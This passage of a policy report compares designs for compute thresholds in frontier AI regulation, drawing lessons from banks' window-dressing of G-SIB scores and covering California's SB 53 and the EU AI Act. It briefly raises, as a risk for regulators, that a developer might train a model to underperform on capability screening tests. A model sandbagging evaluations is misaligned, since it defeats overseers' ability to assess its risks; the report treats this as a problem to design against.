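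A fall in December doesn't prove manipulation, since customers also trade less over the holidays. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, found a way to separate manipulation from this seasonal effect. The score sorts banks into wide bands, and a bank that moves up a band must hold additional capital worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more). For a bank with €1 trillion of these, half a per cent is €5 billion. Banks near the edge of a band therefore have much more to gain from a small cut in their score than banks in the middle.

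The study compared the two groups among 70 banks from 2010 to 2022. The groups behaved similarly before the rules took effect in 2016. Afterwards, the banks near an edge cut their year-end derivatives contracts significantly more than the others. The study attributes a fall of about €30 trillion to the rules, even though the derivatives measure makes up less than 7 per cent of the score. That is around half of the total year-end fall and 5 per cent of the world market. The results for repos pointed the same way but were weaker.

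Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that year-end falls lowered capital requirements for up to 13 European banks from 2014 to 2020, and that three of these escaped the G-SIB label. Torstensson and Welz put the average distortion at only about 7 basis points for European G-SIBs, but it reached 38 for some banks, and even a few points can matter near the edge of a band. *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*, by the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest American banks, questions the evidence of window dressing. But the holidays don't easily explain the difference between banks near an edge and the rest, since they affect both groups.

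The Basel Committee called window dressing "unacceptable" in 2018 but did not propose measures against it until March 2024, and it published the final ones on October 16, 2026 (Basel Committee, 2026).

The United States calculates a second score that other banks can't affect. It multiplies most of a bank's figures by fixed numbers instead of dividing them by a world total, and the bank has to meet whichever requirement is higher. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) explains that officials chose fixed numbers in 2015 so that banks could predict their own scores. The fixed numbers then went out of date, as fixed thresholds usually do. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the fixed scores of the eight American G-SIBs rose by 18 per cent in total, while their relative scores fell by 3 per cent. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker,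 2026) reported in December that six American banks faced higher requirements under the American rules than under the Basel rules.

In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed dividing the fixed numbers by 1.2 and then adjusting them every year for growth in the American economy. A bank can't change national output by cutting its derivatives in December, so the proposal removes the incentive for window dressing that comes from rivals' figures. But banks can still lobby over the formula. The Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* proposes adjusting for all growth since the end of 2012, which it puts at 91 per cent. A bank that scores 600 points with the fixed numbers would score 500 under the Federal Reserve's plan and 314 under the Forum's.

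Banks also disagree with one another about the current formula, which divides a bank's short-term market borrowing by its risk-weighted assets and so favours banks with a lot of those assets. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that JPMorganChase and Bank of America raised concerns about a plan to stop dividing by these assets, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finish the rule in December.

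AI developers can't copy the banks exactly, because they can't temporarily shrink a finished training run, but they can choose when to release a model. Suppose a model took 8 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and everyone expects it to rise to 10^26 on January 1. If only the threshold on the release date counts, the developer can avoid all its duties under the rule by waiting from December to January. Banks mostly chose moves that were cheap and easy to reverse. For AI developers, those moves are delaying releases, withholding compute figures and disputing the formula, rather than paying for a $14 billion training run.

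### What each defence costs

Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the reference point at the start of each period, which means that a sudden large run exempts nobody until the next reset. A longer lag delays any benefit to a manipulator, but the threshold also falls behind the real frontier, by a factor of five after a year at the growth rate used earlier. Lawmakers could correct for this by setting the threshold at half of last year's largest run, but they would then depend on a growth forecast, as they would with a scheduled increase.

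The equivalent for banks is to average figures from across the year. Torstensson and Welz point out that the year-end figure makes up a quarter of an average of quarter-ends and a twelfth of an average of month-ends. Averaging daily figures would remove most of the distortion, but banks and supervisors would have more data to collect and check. For AI, more frequent resets would reduce the gain from delaying a release, because each change in the threshold would be smaller. They would also give a company quicker relief after a very large run, so a regulator can't fully protect against both.

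A single very large run moves the median of the top five developers less than it moves the maximum, but a median requires reliable figures for all five and gives less protection against secrecy. If the leader in the six-company example hid its run, the largest known run would fall from 5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^26, and a threshold set at one-tenth of it would fall by 40 per cent. With a median, the sixth developer would join the top five, the reference point would fall from 2 × 10^26 to 10^26, and the threshold would fall by half. The rule also has to count developers rather than models, or one company could fill three of the five places.

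**Leaving out a developer's own runs.** Shleifer's idea, applied to AI, would set each developer's threshold at one tenth of the largest run by any other developer. If the leader trained a model with 10^28 operations, its rivals' threshold would rise to 10^27, but its own would be 3 × 10^25, one tenth of the runner-up's largest run. The leader could no longer exempt its own smaller models by training a larger one. The drawback is unequal treatment, since a rival's model of 3 × 10^26 would have no duties while a similar one from the leader would. Two companies could also raise each other's thresholds, which is the kind of collusion that Potters and colleagues observed.

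If developers must confidentially report every large run to the regulator, including runs for unreleased models, the official frontier no longer depends on what they choose to announce. The European Commission already receives notifications of models above 10^25 operations. But a published threshold can reveal the confidential figures. If the threshold is one tenth of the largest run, anyone who knows this can multiply it by ten to get the size of that run. A threshold based on a median reveals one developer's total, but not which developer's. Rounding the threshold hides more but makes it less accurate.

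Secrecy also makes the regulator's mistakes harder to find. The Basel Committee (2025), which scores the banks, publishes the world totals and each bank's own figures so that outsiders can repeat the calculation. An AI regulator that kept everything confidential would need independent auditors instead. It would also learn little about foreign developers that don't do business in its territory.

Reporting works only if companies tell the truth, which the regulator can encourage with rewards as well as penalties. In a model with two identical companies, Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, found that collusion is harder to sustain if the regulator rewards the one that tells the truth. For an AI company, the reward might be a faster review. Rewarding it with lighter duties instead would weaken the protection the regulator was trying to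 secure.

**Limits on movement.** A cap protects against a sudden jump, but it restricts the response to real progress as well as to manipulation. If several companies did move to runs of 10^28 within a year, a line capped at threefold growth would cover many more models than intended until it caught up. With a one-way limit, like the SCALE Act's rule against lowering the chip limit, somebody who persuaded officials to overestimate Huawei once would benefit for years. The Federal Reserve's proposal similarly makes no adjustment when average growth is negative, but the aim there is to avoid raising capital requirements during a recession.

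Lawmakers can write anti-avoidance rules that count all the stages of training a model together, treat a company and its subsidiaries as one developer, and ignore operations that served no real training purpose. New York's 2025 bill did some of this for distilled models. Officials have to use judgement in applying such rules, because an honest developer may also train several small models or stop a run early. Companies then have to guess how officials will interpret what they do.

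Correcting one case may not be enough. Bank supervisors can move a bank into a different band if they think its score is misleading, but Torstensson and Welz note that this does not change the world totals, so every other bank's score stays distorted. An AI regulator that caught a company hiding its largest training run would have to recalculate the threshold for everyone and decide what to do about models other developers had released in the meantime.

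**Smaller steps.** Banks close to the edge of a wide band manipulated their scores the most. The Federal Reserve wants to make its bands narrower, so that a small change in score brings only a small change in required capital. AI duties could increase gradually too, with, for example, a short report required at a twentieth of the frontier and full testing at a fifth. A developer would then gain less by staying just below any one threshold. But a legislature would have to set more thresholds, and companies would have more of them to dispute. Some duties, such as getting permission before release, are also hard to divide into steps.

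## Who should update the line, and can fixed and relative tests be combined?

Any threshold needs to be kept up to date. A legislature can amend the number itself, let an agency change it, or write a formula that changes it automatically. The table compares these options for the United States. Its first two columns draw mainly on *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI.

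| | Legislature amends the number | Agency changes it | Formula changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slowest, because a bill can fail at many stages | Several months to several years | Immediate, on a date known in advance |
| Legal certainty | High once the law passes | Lower, because companies can challenge the rule in court | High if the inputs are public |
| Exposure to lobbying | Companies can ask for changes to the whole law | Companies can lobby over the proposal and sue over the result | Mostly while legislators write the formula, then over the data |
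| Legal limits | Few beyond the constitution | The agency needs clear authority from the legislature | Officials can't respond to anything the drafters left out |

Agencies usually know the subject better than legislators do, but their procedures take time too. A federal agency normally publishes a proposal, takes comments, answers them, publishes the final rule and waits 30 to 60 days before applying it. If the rule is economically significant, a White House office also reviews it, which typically adds several months. An agency can skip some of these steps for "good cause", as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on AI chips. Congress can also shorten the procedure by statute or set the agency a deadline.

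Court challenges became a bigger risk in 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Until then, if a federal statute was ambiguous, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of it. Now they decide for themselves which reading is best. The institute gives the example of a 2010 rule in which the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one with an output of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower isn't small. The court upheld the department's figure in 2011, but the department would have a weaker case today, because Congress never expressly asked it to define the term. An agency that set its own numerical threshold for a "frontier model" could face the same argument.

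Congress can prevent this by expressly telling an agency to define the term and update the definition, but deciding how broad that power should be is harder. An agency that may change only a compute figure might be unable to switch to capability tests when compute stops being a good measure. A very broad power could conflict with the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. The institute imagines an agency that has relied on a compute threshold for ten years and then adds a capability test to cover a new kind of system that needs little compute. A court inclined against regulation might rule that Congress never clearly authorised the new test. Naming both measures in the statute from the start would make that ruling less likely.

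A formula avoids most of these disputes because the legislature has already decided how the threshold will change, but it needs an input that people accept. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar figures for inflation every year, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, while leaving the compute figure to an agency from 2027. Governments publish official statistics on inflation but not on the size of the largest training run. To use a frontier-relative formula, officials would have to estimate that size, and companies could dispute the estimate.

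Legislators also have to decide what happens if officials do nothing. Under SB 1047, the threshold would have stayed fixed at 10^26 until the agency adopted another. A statute could instead adjust the threshold by formula every January unless the agency publishes a different figure and its reasons. The 1979 indexing clause was similar, but its increases were optional.

### How California gave up delegated power

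The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General redefine the "large developers" covered by the law, starting in January 2027 and with updates every year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Attorney General could have included only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller or trailing developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to propose a solution to the Legislature, which would have needed to pass a new law to cover them.

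To address opponents' concerns, legislators had removed the power by September, according to a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The same amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the law's weakening to technology industry lobbying. Any later bill to change the compute threshold would give companies another chance to seek concessions on other parts of the law.

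The final law requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Legislature does not have to adopt them. SB 53 passed in September and took effect the following January. If the Legislature accepted a recommendation made on January 1, 2027, and followed the same calendar, the change would take effect in January 2028. During that year, at the rates used earlier, the largest training run would grow fivefold and the compute needed for a given capability would fall to about a third.

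The California Department of Technology took comments through an online form until June 1, 2026, and planned to review only those that arrived in time. The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute both came later, so no comment submitted on time could have raised them. The department can still consider them because it has to assess recent evidence.

The first report is due by January 1, 2027. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official register of agency reports, showed no filing in August 2026, and the department does not seem to have published the report by early December. The Government Operations Agency's November report is separate. Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked that agency about on-site auditors, independent checks of companies' safety documents, a "kill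 switch" and the definition of a safety incident, but not about which models should count as frontier models.

Groups with different views of regulation agree that the definitions in California's AI law matter. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps updating its definition of the frontier. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) includes the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will affect for years how California manages AI risks.

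### Which rule fits California's criteria?

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider advice from academics, companies, open-source developers and governments, as well as similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. If the federal government adopts its own definition, the department must align with it as far as the purposes of California's law allow, so California could end up using a federal threshold.

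The remaining criteria concern the test itself: it should be simple, outsiders should be able to verify the result, and developers should be able to tell before training or releasing a model whether the law will cover them. The table applies these criteria to four kinds of test. The last row adds the law's aim of covering models and developers "at the frontier".

| | Fixed at 10^26 | One tenth of the largest run | Within a set distance of the best test score | Revenue above $500 million |
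|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known before training | Yes, from planned parameters and tokens | Only if officials publish the line in advance | No | Yes, from last year's accounts |
| Simple | Yes, once the law specifies which training stages count | Less so, because it needs the leader's total as well | No, because officials must choose tests and a scoring method | Yes |
| Verifiable by outsiders | Roughly, with errors of about threefold | Less well, because both totals may be wrong | Yes for released models | Yes if the company publishes accounts |
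| Stays at the frontier | No | Yes, while the largest runs produce the best models | Yes | No, because it measures size |

A fixed number does better on the three practical criteria, but a relative line better serves the law's aim. The department could get much of the benefit of both by calculating a relative line once a year and recommending the result as a fixed number. Developers would then need to know only their own training compute. Outsiders would still struggle to check the calculation unless the leading companies disclosed their training compute, and the Legislature would have to pass a new number every year.

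### The European Commission's power

The European Commission can change its threshold without a new statute. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, it "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the 10^25 figure "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament or the member governments can block a delegated act, normally within three months.

The Act mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold. These trends call for opposite adjustments, so the Act leaves the Commission to decide whether to raise or lower it.

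The Commission doesn't appear to have used this power as of early December 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year. The Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which could help it identify strong models below the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

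The delay has some justification. The rules for general-purpose models were due to become enforceable in August, and companies had been preparing for a threshold of 10^25. Bertuzzi describes the decision as a test of whether the law can adapt to the market and remain predictable.

The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend its threshold, while California is only required to reassess its own. The difference has had little effect so far, since both the EU and California still use the number their legislators first chose. The center wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a "dynamic definition" based on dangerous capabilities.

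### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

A legislator can also make a threshold less dependent on updates by combining it with a second test. The law covers fewer models than either test would alone if a model must meet both, and more if meeting one is enough. The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 joined its compute and performance tests with "or", which guarded against covering too few models. The final bill instead joined compute and cost tests with "and", which guarded against covering too many.

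Export rules often set conditions for permission, as the January 2026 chip rule does, so each added condition makes the control stricter.

A regulator could combine fixed and relative tests for models by using a fixed threshold for basic duties and a relative one for more demanding duties. Suppose developers must secure models trained with more than 10^25 operations and report incidents involving them, while specialists test only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. In the second year of the ten-model example, the basic duties would apply to nine models and the specialist tests to three (A, G and H). If a company then trained a model with 10^28 operations, the upper threshold would rise to 10^27. Models A and H would no longer need specialist tests, but the basic duties would still apply to them, so a company that manipulated the frontier would gain only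 a partial exemption.

The lower threshold would still become less accurate in both directions over time, and its basic duties would have to be light enough for the startups that gradually cross it. The upper tier misses model I, which has the second-best score of the ten. Lawmakers could define that tier by test scores instead, but developers would then find it harder to predict which duties would apply to them.

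### Adding the size of the company

A low compute threshold combined with a size test can cover efficient models from rich companies without burdening startups. Anthropic's proposal of 10^25 operations for large developers is one example. SB 53 also combines the two tests, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this as a way to cover the largest developers and riskiest models while sparing smaller companies. But SB 53's compute threshold is ten times as high, and it excludes models below that threshold even when their developer is very large.

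Revenue is a poor measure of what a young company can build. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, and investors could pay for it before the company had any customers. A revenue test would also miss a company that keeps its best models for its own use. A test of research spending would cover both kinds of company if their budgets were large enough.

A proposed California ballot initiative uses several measures of size. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* lists the following:

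- a valuation above $10 billion
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- more than 500 employees working on AI
- training above 10^26 operations, or a threshold that regulators set later

A company would also have to develop or control systems above a capability threshold. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), a new seven-member commission would set this threshold and decide each year which companies to regulate. The office estimates the state's costs at tens of millions of dollars a year. Fees, assessments and penalties on the companies would generally cover these costs.

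Dollar thresholds also become outdated, but slowly. With inflation of 3 per cent a year, $500 million loses half its value in about 23 years, whereas the largest training runs grow tenfold in 17 months at the recent rate. Industry growth matters more than inflation, since companies that were small when legislators wrote the law may later pass $500 million.

### Compute first, capability tests second

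Regulators can also use compute as an "initial filter", in Heim and Koessler's phrase, and base the heavier duties on later tests. Suppose 60 models pass the filter and six of them are dangerous. A quick test that catches five of the six and wrongly flags six harmless models would leave specialists 11 models to examine instead of 60, but it would miss one dangerous model. Regulators could catch that model by making the quick test more sensitive, but they would then have more false alarms to investigate.

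A dangerous model that fell below the filter would not be tested, so the threshold has to start low and fall as methods improve. A developer might also train its model to do badly on the quick test. Officials could reduce both problems by keeping the right to test any model, as the European Commission does to some extent. According to the Commission's *Article 51*, it can classify a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

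President Biden's 2023 order also contained both kinds of test. Its main definition described models that perform well at tasks posing serious security risks, such as helping non-experts make weapons. The 10^26 figure applied only until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, which it was supposed to update regularly. The order gave officials more freedom than SB 1047 would have, since they could choose new measures as well as new numbers.

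### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This approach has several advantages. If the law covers a company because of its total research spending, officials don't have to decide whether reinforcement learning, synthetic data or failed experiments count towards a particular model. The law can also cover efficient models and those the company never releases. Many safety duties, such as protecting weights from theft or letting employees report dangers, concern the whole company anyway. A large developer could hardly cut its research budget enough to escape the rule without falling behind its competitors.

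California nearly adopted such a rule. Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, a company that had trained one model above 10^26 would have counted as a large developer and would have had to publish a transparency report on every new foundation model it released, whatever that model's compute. It could have left harmless models out of its safety protocol if it explained how it chose them. The September amendments confined the law to models above the threshold. If Anthropic has trained at least one model above 10^26, as Nesov thinks likely, the July version would have covered the smaller Claude models that the final law misses.

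The main objection is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) quotes a warning from Bommasani and colleagues that thresholds based on a developer's properties, such as its number of employees, "may inadvertently ignore key players". They thought training compute might be the most attractive measure. The objection is serious because Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as Grok 4, yet its training run would have cost only about $8 million at $2 per chip-hour.

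The strength of the objection depends on which property the law uses. Developers usually spend far more on research than on the final training run, so a spending test would miss fewer of them than a test of staff or revenue. Lawmakers could also cover any company that either spends above a set amount or trains a model above a high compute threshold. Only companies below both limits would be exempt, although efficient developers who stay below both will become more common as training gets cheaper.

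The three federal bills of 2026 mostly take the model-based approach, since they would let a regulator block individual models. The SAFE AI Act would also partly regulate companies, because the regulator could limit the resources developers use to build frontier models.

The executive branch is considering an approach based more on companies. An article in Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Companies could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Such a body could probably update technical rules faster than Congress, but critics fear that the industry would capture it or that its rules would be stifling. The article recommends designing the body's governance carefully to address these concerns. Congress or an agency would still have to define a frontier developer. Otherwise, the body could exempt companies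 by narrowing its own membership.

The table compares the main designs, assuming that computing keeps getting cheaper and training methods keep improving.

| Design | Over-coverage | Under-coverage | Gaming | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Grows as more developers can afford large runs | Grows as methods improve | Developers can stay just below it | High |
| Fixed threshold that an agency can change | Limited if the agency acts in time | Limited if the agency acts in time | Companies can also lobby over each change | High between changes |
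| Share of the largest run | Low while the frontier keeps growing | High for efficient models and for known dangers behind the frontier | One company can move the line for everyone | Low unless officials publish the line in advance |
| Fixed threshold for basic duties, relative one for heavier duties | Grows, but mostly brings light duties | Efficient models can miss either tier | Moving the frontier affects only the heavier duties | High for basic duties, lower for the rest |
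| Low compute threshold and a size test | Low | Small companies with dangerous models | Companies can split up unless the law counts affiliates together | High |
| Compute filter, then capability tests | Low for heavier duties | Models below the filter or missed by the tests | Developers can make models underperform | High for the filter, low for the test results |
| Company spending test covering all its models | Harmless models from large companies | Small companies with dangerous models | Hard for a large developer to avoid | High |
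| Company spending test or a high compute threshold | Slightly higher than with the spending test alone | Small companies with efficient, dangerous models | A developer has to stay below both figures | High |
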